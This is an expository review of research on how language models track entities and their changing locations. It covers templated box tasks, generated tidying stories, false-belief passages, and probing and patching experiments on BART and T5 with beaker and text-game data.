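# How language models track entities and changing states in synthetic inventory tasks and in natural narratives

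## What binding and state tracking are, and what kinds of text they are tested on

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Good prediction often depends on facts about the things in the passage. If a character in a story puts a ring in a drawer and later opens the drawer, the likely next words depend on whether anyone has moved the ring. Linguists and computer scientists call the ability to keep track of such facts entity tracking. An entity is any person, object or place that a text introduces and can refer back to.

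Binding means representing which attribute, object or place belongs to which entity, and state tracking means keeping those bindings correct as the text describes changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, treat binding as a prerequisite for state tracking. A model needs only binding to complete "The apple is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the", but if the text then says the apple was removed, that binding is out of date. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish state tracking from two related skills, which are recognising that a phrase introduces something new and recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). Their example is a recipe in which eggs, sugar and flour become "a light batter", which the next sentence calls "the final batter".

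People who read stories need both abilities. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews evidence that readers remember a text's wording and also build a situation model, a mental representation of the people, places, objects and events it describes. In one experiment, readers were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if the runner in the story had taken the sweatshirt off before jogging than if he had put it on, although the word appeared equally far back in both texts. Zwaan and Radvansky also found no strong evidence that readers track locations unless prompted, which is relevant when a model fails to track them.

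Since about 2023, researchers have worked out part of how language models bind entities to their attributes and update their states, mostly using formulaic lists of boxes and their contents. It is much less clear whether models use the same mechanisms when they process a story.

### How a transformer processes a passage

Most current language models are transformers that process text from left to right. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point the vector reflects only the token and its position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same general meaning in every context. Only later does the model use nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" to interpret it as a riverbank.

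That later processing happens in a stack of layers; the 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some component cancels it. The vector can have thousands of dimensions, so different components can use different subspaces (sets of directions within the vector) without interfering with one another.

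Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the current position and every earlier one, gathers information mainly from those that score highest, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that different weights control where a head reads from and what it copies, so the two are separable. Other parts of a layer work on one position at a time. At the last token, the model turns the final residual stream vector into a score for every possible next token.

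In a left-to-right language model, the prediction of token *j* + 1 can depend only on tokens 0 to *j*, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states formally. In the text "The apple is in Box 1. Move the apple to Box 2.", the vectors at the first sentence's tokens cannot reflect the move, because the model computed them without access to the second sentence. The model must either write an updated location at a later token or combine the two sentences only when a question arrives. T5 and BART, two older models in this literature, each have an encoder that processes the whole passage at once, so the vector at an early word can carry the outcome of a later event. Findings about where those models store a state may therefore not hold for left-to-right models.

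### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual linear form as ŷ = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector, *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. For example, *h* might come from the last token of a passage, and ŷ might be the number of the box that holds the apple. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether statements such as "the chest is empty" were true at a given point in a text. They kept the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer from traces of the wording, and its success would reveal little about the model.

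Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates this with a toy network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers. Its first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, its second holds the sum of all three, and its third holds the last number alone. Only the second unit feeds the output. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit recovers 2 + 3 without error, but setting that unit to 1,000 leaves the output at 9.

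Networks that learn from data show the same gap. In experiments on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that they encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this more directly by splitting a model's activations into features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more often than deleting equally many features that only the probe used. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. So a probe may pick up some of what the model uses, but its accuracy does not show which part.

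To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its activations and observe how its output changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. For example, the first input might be "The apple is in Box 1, the bell is in Box 2. Box 1 contains the", and the second "The map is in Box 2, the watch is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The correct answers are "apple" and "watch". Researchers then copy the vector at the final "the", at some middle layer, from the second run into the first. If the model still answers "apple", the copied vector made no difference to the answer. If it answers "watch", the vector carried the name of the object. The answer "bell" is more interesting because it is correct for neither input. It means that the vector carried something like "second in the list",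 which later layers used to retrieve the second object in the first text. Tang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this design.

Interventions depend on counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in a controlled way. Templates can generate thousands of these pairs. In a novel, changing one fact tends to require changes to other sentences, which is probably a large part of why so few interventions use novels.

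A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together produce most of its behaviour on a task. To find one, Tang and colleagues replace the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a counterfactual input and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer changes. They add the heads with the largest effect to the circuit, then repeat the search to find which heads feed into those. This procedure finds a circuit for a particular set of prompts and does not guarantee that the model uses the same circuit on other text.

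### One situation in three kinds of text

The box task is a templated test that lists the contents of boxes, describes operations on them and asks what one box contains. The example below first presents a small event, a letter changing hands while inside a coat, as a box-task prompt.

> The letter is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2. Move the letter from Box 0 to Box 1. Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the

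Box 1 stands in for the coat and Box 2 for the person who receives it. The right answer is the book, the key and the letter. Next, the same event as the transcript of a text game, in which a player types commands (after the ">" sign) and the program replies:

> You are standing in a hallway. A coat hangs from a hook. There is a letter here. > take letter. Taken. > put letter in coat. Done. > give coat to Colin. Colin puts on the coat and leaves.

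And as a story:

> Ruth slipped the letter into her brother's grey coat. When the cab came she handed the old thing to Colin, who put it on and ran out into the rain.

Every object in the box prompt keeps one name, but in the story the coat is "her brother's grey coat", then "the old thing", then "it". Until Colin puts the coat on, "the old thing" could conceivably mean the letter. A model that binds the letter to the coat has to connect all three mentions before it can use that binding.

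The story also nests one container in another. The letter is in the coat Colin is wearing, so it is out in the rain with him. In the box task, only the contents of the boxes move. The nearest equivalent is the "move the contents" operation, which Kim and Schuster added to some of their prompts because it moves objects without naming them.

No sentence in the story gives the letter's final location or mentions that Ruth no longer has it. Text games also have unstated consequences. Li and colleagues use the example of a player who picks up a key, which leaves a chest empty, though the text never mentions this. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the opening of the game Zork, in which the player takes a leaflet from a mailbox and the whole reply is "Taken." But a game program keeps an exact record of every object, so a researcher can check any inference against it. A story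 has no such record, and a question about it, such as whether Colin knows about the letter, often has no single right answer.

Following the story takes world knowledge, because a reader has to know that handing over a coat hands over whatever is in it. But world knowledge also makes the test less reliable. Letters are often in coats, so a model could answer "in the coat" from that association alone. Kim and Schuster make the same point about eggs, which tend to end up in bowls. They put books, rocks and brains in numbered boxes so that a model could not guess the answer from such associations.

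### From templates to novels

Much of the research uses artificial text because of that worry. Kim and Schuster wanted states that a model could not predict from any single word, and judged that existing material such as recipes and science texts could not guarantee this. So they wrote a program that places objects from a list of 100 nouns in seven boxes and applies twelve random operations. The program describes everything in fixed sentence patterns, which puts its text at the template end of the scale.

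Paraphrase, which describes the same events in other words, is one step closer to natural narrative. Kim and Schuster made a second template in which "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" becomes "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C". The two versions share almost no words, but a program still fills the slots in the template. A freer paraphrase, by a person or a language model, varies the sentence structure from one example to the next.

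TextWorld, a text-game generator that Côté and colleagues built, produces its descriptions from a grammar with synonyms, so a container may be called a chest or a cabinet. Some datasets combine human-written and generated text. In the Alchemy data that Li and colleagues used, people wrote the instructions for pouring and draining beakers, while a fixed formula supplied the opening description. For their intervention experiment, the researchers switched to machine-generated instructions, which made the results easier to score.

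The next kind of text is the generated story, produced by a template or a language model. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models and people on short narratives about a woman who tidies her room. She puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves one and then the other, and glances out of the window. The text is readable and has pronouns, but a program generates it from six names, twelve objects and four locations, and the only changes are in location.

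Narratives that people wrote with no experiment in mind, such as fairy tales and novels, are at the far end. The short passages that psychologists write for experiments, like the one about the sweatshirt, do not belong there, even though people wrote them too.

Researchers use the word "naturalistic" for such different kinds of text that it is safer to classify the text by who or what wrote it. Kim and Schuster apply the word to their templated box descriptions, and Drożdż and Heilbron apply it to the tidying stories. Tang and colleagues apply it to box prompts, to contrast them with the symbol sequences used to train toy models.

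### Four senses of "the same means"

Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether the circuits that others found on structured tasks also operate on more natural text. A yes to that question could mean several things. For a box prompt and the letter story, a model might have in common:

1. The same answers. It gets both right, or fails on both in the same way. Accuracy tests can establish this, but two quite different internal routes can lead to the same answer.
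2. The same abstract variable. Both answers depend on the same kind of information, for instance a tag for "second entity mentioned", wherever the model stores it. To show this, a researcher has to intervene on each text and see the answer move as the variable predicts.
3. The same activation subspace. The variable also occupies the same directions in the residual stream, so that a patch confined to directions found on box prompts works on the story without any refitting.
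4. The same attention heads. The components that move the information are the same ones, which takes a circuit for each text and a comparison between them.

Even within the box task, two circuits can use different heads for similar work. Tang and colleagues compared how CodeLlama-13B retrieves an object from the opening description with how it retrieves one that a later "Put" sentence adds. The directions that carried positional information for one kind of object worked just as well for the other. The two circuits shared a noticeable number of heads in their later stages but hardly any in their earlier ones. Yet when the researchers transplanted the earliest group of heads from one circuit to the other, it still did much the same job. Sharing a head doesn't guarantee a similar function either, because a single head may copy one kind of information in a list of boxes and another kind in a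 story.

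## Accuracy on box tasks and on short stories

### The box task

In Kim and Schuster's box task, each scenario has seven boxes, which start with about two objects each and can hold at most three. Twelve operations then add, remove or move objects. The researchers cut the text off before the first operation and after each one, and ask about all seven boxes each time, so one scenario yields 7 × 13 = 91 test items. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and nothing else.

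In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass then goes to Box 4 and a guitar goes into Box 6, with changes to other boxes in between. Box 6 now holds the guitar and the knife, but a model that repeats the opening description will answer "the glass and the knife". Kim and Schuster compare models with a random baseline that picks zero to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. Here the candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar, so if every number of objects is equally likely, the baseline is right one time in twelve.

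Many of the 91 items require no tracking at all. An operation changes at most two boxes, so early in a scenario most boxes still hold what they held at the start, and a model can copy the answer from the opening description. For this reason Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that have affected the queried box. (They argue that unchanged items also inflated earlier results from probes.)

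Later results in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) show how misleading a single average can be. LLaMA 7B's overall accuracy was 28.7%, above the random baseline of 21.1%, but it answered 97.9% of items correctly when no operation had touched the box and 0.7% when one had. With two operations its accuracy rose to 10.5%, probably because two operations can cancel out and make the opening description correct again.

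Kim and Schuster ran their GPT-3 experiments in January 2023, giving each model two worked examples before the test item. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the opening description. So did two versions of Flan-T5, a smaller model tuned to follow instructions. In this first comparison, only text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations it was still right in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-4 did considerably better, though its accuracy also fell with more operations.

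Some variants of the task made copying and slot-filling harder. When the worked examples used different wording from the test items, text-davinci-003 lost a little accuracy on boxes with more than two operations. It did worse when an operation moved "the contents" of a box, or mentioned "the guitar" when there were two and only the current state showed which one was meant. On those items, its accuracy was above the baseline at first but approached it as the number of operations grew.

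The researchers also trained the 2020 model T5 directly on the task. It was then almost perfect on new scenarios in the same format, whereas a copy trained from random weights nearly always answered that the box was empty. When T5 was trained on sequences of at most two operations, it still got over 45% of longer sequences right. But when the wording also differed from the training examples, it did no better than the random baseline.

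### Code in the training data

OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on a mixture of text and code, and the GPT-3 models mainly on text. Kim and Schuster compared three models of each kind, and all three GPT-3.5 models did better. One of them, code-davinci-002, had no additional training on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. They guessed that code gives models practice at tracking changing states, because understanding a program requires keeping track of the values of its variables.

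OpenAI published little about how these models differed, so Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with open models. Each pair consisted of an existing model and a version of it that developers had trained further on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of operations that affected the box.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
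| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Code Llama 7B | 90.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97.2 | 57.5 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.1 | 25.2 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| Code Llama 13B | 95.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.0 | 71.9 | 43.7 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99.4 | 76.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 41.0 |

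Extra training on code helped in every pair, but by very different amounts. Code Llama 7B still scored below the baseline on changed boxes, while DeepSeek-Coder, which is the same size, scored far above it. Kim and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-Coder was trained on two trillion additional tokens of code and Code Llama on 500 billion. Extra training on mathematics did not help consistently, although most of the mathematical datasets were much smaller.

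In the 70B rows, Llama 2 beat the baseline by a wide margin without special training on code, which casts some doubt on the idea that a model needs such training. It had still seen some code, since Kim and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of the growing practice of including code in general training data. Each code model had also trained for longer than the model it was compared with, and no pair includes a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary prose. The gains are large enough that code itself probably contributed, but the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from further training of any kind.

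### Stories about tidying a room

The box task requires something people rarely do when they read. In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron published their tidying stories as a test meant to come closer to ordinary comprehension. The stories have five levels of complexity. At level 1 the woman puts one object in one container, and at level 2 she then moves it to another. Level 3 has two objects and three containers, level 4 has three objects whose moves interleave, and level 5 has four objects and four containers. Drożdż and Heilbron gave level 5 only to the models, because people in a pilot had already found level 4 demanding.

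The test has two formats. In the explicit format, people and models had to state the object's location. In the implicit format, people chose between two answers, while the researchers checked which of two continuations of the story a model assigned the higher probability.

The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond. Accuracy averaged 75.3% in the explicit format and 79.3% in the implicit one. Between levels 1 and 4, it fell from 87.2% to 65.0% in the explicit format and from 89.0% to 76.0% in the implicit one. Longer stories also put more text between an object and the question, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. Complexity still had a significant effect on accuracy, but how recently the object had appeared did not.

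These averages are a rough measure of human ability. The analysis excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a format, which must have raised the averages somewhat. This left 41 people in one format and 43 in the other. But people still missed more than one in ten questions at level 1, where the only event is someone putting a book in a basket. Inattention or time pressure probably explains many of those errors. The participants also seem to have answered from memory, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of the story when it receives the question. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text.

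Drożdż and Heilbron tested two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, in a range of sizes. In the implicit format, Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers say it reached human-level accuracy at 410 million. OLMo 2 already scored 88.5% at its smallest size, one billion parameters. Its accuracy fell as the stories became more complex, by 18 points at one billion parameters but by only 7 at 13 billion. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored below the 13-billion one, which Drożdż and Heilbron tentatively attribute to changes in how its developers trained it. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were close to perfect at every level of complexity in both formats.

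To test whether models relied on associations between particular objects and containers, the researchers also replaced the everyday objects. Some stories used invented words, such as "gallel" for "wallet", and in others the character put away a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. The models were sensitive to the change, since they assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower. This is good evidence that they did not rely on such associations.

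### Why the estimates of scale differ

On the box task, GPT-3 failed despite having 175 billion parameters, and the smallest models that did well had seven billion and were trained on a great deal of extra code. On the tidying stories, a model with 410 million parameters matched people. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the box task results reflect the task's procedural demands, not a limit on entity tracking. That may be right, but the two tests differ in several ways, so something else could explain the gap.

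| | Box task | Tidying stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this box contain? | Where is this object? |
| Answer | A complete list of objects | One word, or a choice between two continuations |
| Items to track | Seven boxes, about 14 objects at the start, up to 12 operations | At most four objects and four containers |
| Style | Numbered boxes and commands | A woman tidying her room |
| Score from guessing | About 18% after one operation | 50% with two continuations |

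The answer format alone has a large effect. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B scored 78.0% when it only had to prefer one of two continuations, and 55.3% when it had to name the container. At 13 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned model named the right container 65.6% of the time, which is below the human average, although it also faced the hardest level. So the claim that small models match people holds only for the two-way choice. Format also matters in the box task, where Llama 2 70B's overall score rose from 55.0% to 62.1% when Kim and colleagues forced it to keep to the expected sentence pattern.

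The form of the question probably affects accuracy as well. A model asked where the wallet is has to look up only one object, while a model asked what is in Box 6 has to find every object currently there and leave out those that have moved away. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, kept the box wording but asked for the location of an object. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, did well enough with three boxes, three objects and two moves for them to study its internal workings. This problem is much shorter than Kim and Schuster's, so the result does not isolate the effect of the question, but it suggests that a small model can handle text about numbered boxes if the rest of the task is easy.

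Measuring how much of the gap is due to style would require asking the same models for locations in box prompts and for contents in stories, with the same number of objects in each. Neither research group did this.

The stories also cannot show that models learn to track entities without training on code, because both Pythia and OLMo 2 had code in their training data, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. Like the box prompts, the stories come from templates, so their sentences follow the same few patterns. The researchers make no claim about discourse comprehension in general, and mention that much larger models are still worse than people at finding plot holes.

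### The last container named with the object

The fixed patterns may also make the stories easier than they look. In one published example, Emma puts a wallet into a bag, moves it from the bag to the box and glances out of the window. In the correct continuation, she later picks up the wallet from the box and places it into the bag. In the incorrect one, she picks it up from the bag and places it into the basket. A reader can identify the correct continuation without following the wallet through the story, by finding the last sentence that mentions it and taking the last container named in that sentence.

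Drożdż and Heilbron do not report how well this rule does, but it gives the right location in all 22 example stories in their appendix. An even cruder rule, which ignores the object and takes the last container named in the story, is right in 12. Both counts come from applying the rules to the examples by hand, not from the study. The full set of stories could contain exceptions to the first rule, but that seems unlikely because the examples cover every combination of complexity level and queried object.

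The experiment's controls do not rule this out. The rule still applies when "gallel" replaces "wallet". It also applies when the questions are about objects from different parts of the story, because it depends on the latest mention of the object, however far back that is.

To follow the rule, a model still has to bind each container to the right object, among up to four objects, and use the latest binding rather than earlier ones. The smallest Pythia model could barely do that. A model with high accuracy on these stories may update the wallet's location as it reads, but it could equally store both sentences and retrieve the later one when the question arrives. In GPT-2 XL, the attention heads that mattered most for the answer attended strongly to the destination in the queried object's last move, which is compatible with this shortcut.

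The rule fails on other kinds of text. In the box task, "Remove the mirror from Box 3" names Box 3 just as the mirror leaves it, and "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" names no object. In the story about Ruth's letter, the last place named with the letter is the coat, but the rule does not account for Colin having carried it off. A harder set of tidying stories could include a sentence such as "She empties the box into the basket," which does not mention the wallet.

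The two continuations differ in two words, the container the object comes from and the one it goes into, and the score depends on both. In Emma's story, the incorrect continuation ends with "basket", a word that has not appeared before, while both containers in the correct continuation have already been mentioned. A model that merely tends to repeat earlier words would lean towards the correct answer. The published level 1 example has the same imbalance, but the examples at levels 3 to 5 do not.

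Some biases of this kind are easy to detect. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) ran tests that compare two sentences on untrained models, which should score at chance if a test is unbiased. This would reveal a bias in the scoring, but not a habit that a model acquires in training, such as repetition. The tests came from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists Kim and Schuster's task among the official ones for 2026. Scores on that task can be hard to interpret. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a model that scored 36.0 on entity tracking, against 28.1 for the baseline, although the models in that study scored at about chance on a grammar test. When Bylinina trained two kinds of model three times each from different random starting points, neither kind was consistently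 better at entity tracking.

Accuracy tests can reveal more if they score different kinds of question separately. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a task in which three to five objects start at named locations and then swap places. Separate questions ask about an object that the last swap moved, an object that no swap moved, and the wording of the last swap. Another question gives the current state in the prompt, so no tracking is needed. Models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. They failed at updating the state, although they still had access to the events. An overall accuracy score would not have distinguished this from forgetting what had happened.

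The type of change matters for current frontier models too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) ranks state-tracking problems by analogy with variables in a program. The easiest problems involve constants. The second kind overwrites a variable with a new value, and the third computes the new value from the old one, as in *x* = *x* + 5. The hardest kind sets one variable to the value of another, or swaps two. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well with constants and overwriting. When updates depended on the old value or involved swaps, their accuracy dropped sharply as the sequences grew longer, and it was near zero on the hardest problems. By this classification, moving the wallet to the box looks like overwriting, because the wallet's earlier location no longer matters. Moving the unnamed contents of a box is closer to setting one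 variable from another, because the result depends on what the box held.

### Locations, characters and beliefs

Stories also have characters, who act and may be wrong about where things are. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested whether models could report basic facts about a scene, and whether this ability appeared earlier in training than sensitivity to a character's beliefs. The study used checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, which are copies saved at different points in training.

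The texts are 192 short passages written from 12 templates for an earlier study. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the right answer is the garage, because he has not seen the move. In a second version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. The passages are a written form of the false belief task, which psychologists use to study how children understand other minds.

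Unlike the tidying stories, the passages control for the order in which locations are named. Each location appears twice, and the researchers varied which one comes first and which comes last. In one version, Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage", so the last place named is the one the wine has left. A model that always chose the last-named container would therefore be wrong in half of the passages.

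Besides asking about David, Rivière and colleagues asked where Marta would look. She always knows where the wine is because she moved it. They also added four factual questions to each passage, 768 in all. These asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who put it in its first location and who moved it to the second. A model got an item right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternative.

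On the belief questions, both model size and the amount of training mattered. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, performed at chance at every size, even though Pythia 12B scored 89.6% on the tidying stories. OLMo 2 1B, trained on four trillion tokens, did not do well either. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in training.

Even then, the wording of the last sentence had a surprisingly large effect. The figures below give the percentage of passages in which OLMo 2 13B preferred the object's original location. They are averaged over the model's checkpoints, so they understate what the finished model could do. The percentages follow directly from the accuracy the researchers report.

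| Last sentence | David did not see the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks…" | 67.5 | 49.7 |
| "David goes to get…" | 29.5 | 21.9 |

The original location is correct in the middle column and incorrect in the right-hand column. Whether David had seen the move shifted the model's preference by 18 points with "thinks" and 8 points without it. The word "thinks" shifted it by 38 points when he had missed the move and 28 points when he had seen it. Much of the apparent success on false beliefs therefore came from a tendency to choose the original location after "thinks". By the end of its main training phase, the model had risen slightly above chance on false beliefs without that word, and later instruction training improved this further.

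OLMo 2 13B learned to answer the factual questions, about the object's first and last locations, earlier in training than the belief questions, and it generally answered them more accurately. This order makes sense if a model has to track where things are before it can track what someone believes about them. The factual results are also better evidence of location tracking than the results from the tidying stories, because the order of mention was balanced.

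But the model did not reliably connect these locations to the characters. It could usually identify Marta as the person who moved the wine to the fridge, yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" it gave the garage a higher probability. It was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta when David had missed the move, although what he saw does not affect what she knows. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, the model favoured Marta over David throughout its training. Rivière and colleagues suspected that the wording might be responsible, because their questions used "put" for one character and "moved" for the other. When they used "put" in both questions, the model still favoured Marta.

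## Reading the state of the world from activations in text games and beaker tasks

An accuracy test shows whether a model gives the right answer, but not whether it had worked out the current state before the question was asked. In 2021, Li and colleagues looked for that state by training probes on the activations of BART and T5 as the models processed transcripts of text games and instructions for handling beakers of coloured liquid. They also replaced some activations to see whether the output would change. Drożdż and Heilbron call the probing work influential, but later analysis showed that most of the probes' accuracy came from easy cases.

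Li and colleagues took their idea of a state from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence of a text as an update to what the listener knows. Linguists call the set of situations consistent with the text so far the information state. A statement is true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After reading only "The chest contains a key," for example, one knows where the key is but not whether anyone has eaten the apple.

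### Who wrote the beaker instructions and the game transcripts

The beaker instructions come from the Alchemy dataset, which Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) built in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* to test programs that turn language into commands. Software generated a random starting arrangement of beakers and five actions, each of which poured, drained or mixed something. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the sequence of states and described each change in their own words.

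Long and colleagues wanted instructions that make sense only in context, such as "mix" or "throw the rest out". These were surprisingly hard to obtain, because "beaker 2" is clearer than "it" and not much longer. They therefore made the software that chose the actions favour beakers and actions from recent steps. As a result, some of the instructions have the pronouns and omissions of ordinary language, but the events they describe are still the software's choices. The opening description lists seven beakers in a fixed form, "the first beaker has 1 green, the second beaker has 2 red".

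A program writes everything in TextWorld, using a grammar that Côté and colleagues say currently works much like a set of templates. Li and colleagues generated transcripts with three automated players, one that played perfectly and two that mixed in random moves. The rooms had the same layout in every game, but the objects varied. They tested the probes on worlds that did not appear in training.

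A player who has never entered the kitchen cannot know what is in it, so many facts about a game are unknown. To identify these facts, the researchers trained another copy of BART to infer facts from transcripts, and labelled a fact unknown when this model's predictions were uncertain. The ground-truth labels therefore depend partly on another language model's predictions.

### The three parts of the probe

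Li and colleagues used small versions of BART and T5, with 139 million and 220 million parameters. They trained both models to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, or the next command and reply in TextWorld. They then froze the encoder, the part that processes the input, and trained a probe on its output.

Kim and Schuster give a short Alchemy example, in which the first beaker has 1 green, the second has 2 red and the third has 3 red. The instructions are "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix." The first beaker ends up with 4 units of brown liquid. To recover this, the probe uses three components:

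1. The proposition embedder turns a candidate statement, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown", into a vector *p*. It runs the statement through the same encoder and averages the vectors at its tokens.
2. The localizer selects the tokens in the passage where the model might store the answer. For the first beaker, these are the tokens of "the first beaker has 1 green" in the opening description, and their average is a vector *h*.
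3. The classifier computes the score *p* · (*Wh* + *b*) for every possible content of the beaker and predicts the one with the highest score. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*.

For TextWorld, the localizer averages all mentions of the relevant objects. The classifier gives each statement three scores, for true, false and unknown.

The choice of tokens in Alchemy is unusual because the probe predicts a beaker's final contents from the vectors of words that describe its initial contents. This can work only because the encoders of BART and T5 are bidirectional, so the vector at "green" can reflect the later pouring and mixing.

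The researchers also tested which tokens held the information. In Alchemy, the probe worked best on the colour word in the description of the beaker in question, and descriptions of other beakers were almost useless. The information was much less local in TextWorld. When the probe classified statements about one object using mentions of an unrelated object, T5's score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

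### What the probe recovered

The table shows the percentage of whole states for which the probe got every statement right. It also shows the percentage of individual beakers, or of objects and pairs of objects in the text games, for which the probe got every statement right.

| | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, beakers | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, objects and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
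| T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| T5 without training on these domains | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Model with random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Always predict no change | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Always predict the most frequent state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The probes did better on T5 and BART than on models with random weights, and most of the improvement came from general pretraining rather than from training on the beaker or game text. This is evidence that the probes were using information the models had computed, since probes that worked out the state from the wording alone should have done almost as well on random weights.

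But the scores for individual beakers and objects overstate the result. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so always predicting no change is right for 62.7% of them, and T5 scores only 13 points higher. In TextWorld, always predicting the most frequent state gets 81.8% of objects and pairs right. The whole-state scores are harder to inflate this way because every Alchemy instruction changes something. On that measure, the better of the two models was wrong about at least one beaker 86% of the time.

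### Unchanged beakers and empty beakers

Kim and Schuster checked which beakers the Alchemy probe got right. In 62.7% of all cases, the beaker still had its initial contents. In another 24.9%, it started with some liquid and ended up empty, often after an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which is enough on its own to reveal the outcome. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial contents with later changes. The probe was right in 3.1% of these cases, compared with 86.8% of the others.

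An error analysis in the original study's appendix helps to explain the 3.1%. When BART's probe was wrong, it always predicted either the beaker's initial contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%). These figures suggest that the probe had learned little more than to sort beakers into unchanged and empty.

The models may still have encoded more of the state than the linear probe recovered. As Kim and Schuster point out, the difficult Alchemy cases also require arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix, and a linear probe may be too simple to recover the result. Li and colleagues trained a much more powerful probe, a full BART decoder, on the same encoder output. It recovered 53.5% of whole states, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe and none when the encoder had random weights. However, a decoder that strong may have computed the state itself instead of reading it from the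 encoder output. Kim and Schuster left open whether the models or the test were at fault.

They had similar doubts about TextWorld. Some statements are true in every game, such as that the bedroom contains a chest of drawers. Even for statements that vary, always giving the most common answer from the training data is right 88.5% of the time. T5's probe scored 96.9%. If the two figures are comparable, that is an improvement of only 8.4 percentage points, though the probe made about a quarter as many errors.

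### Combining activations from two texts

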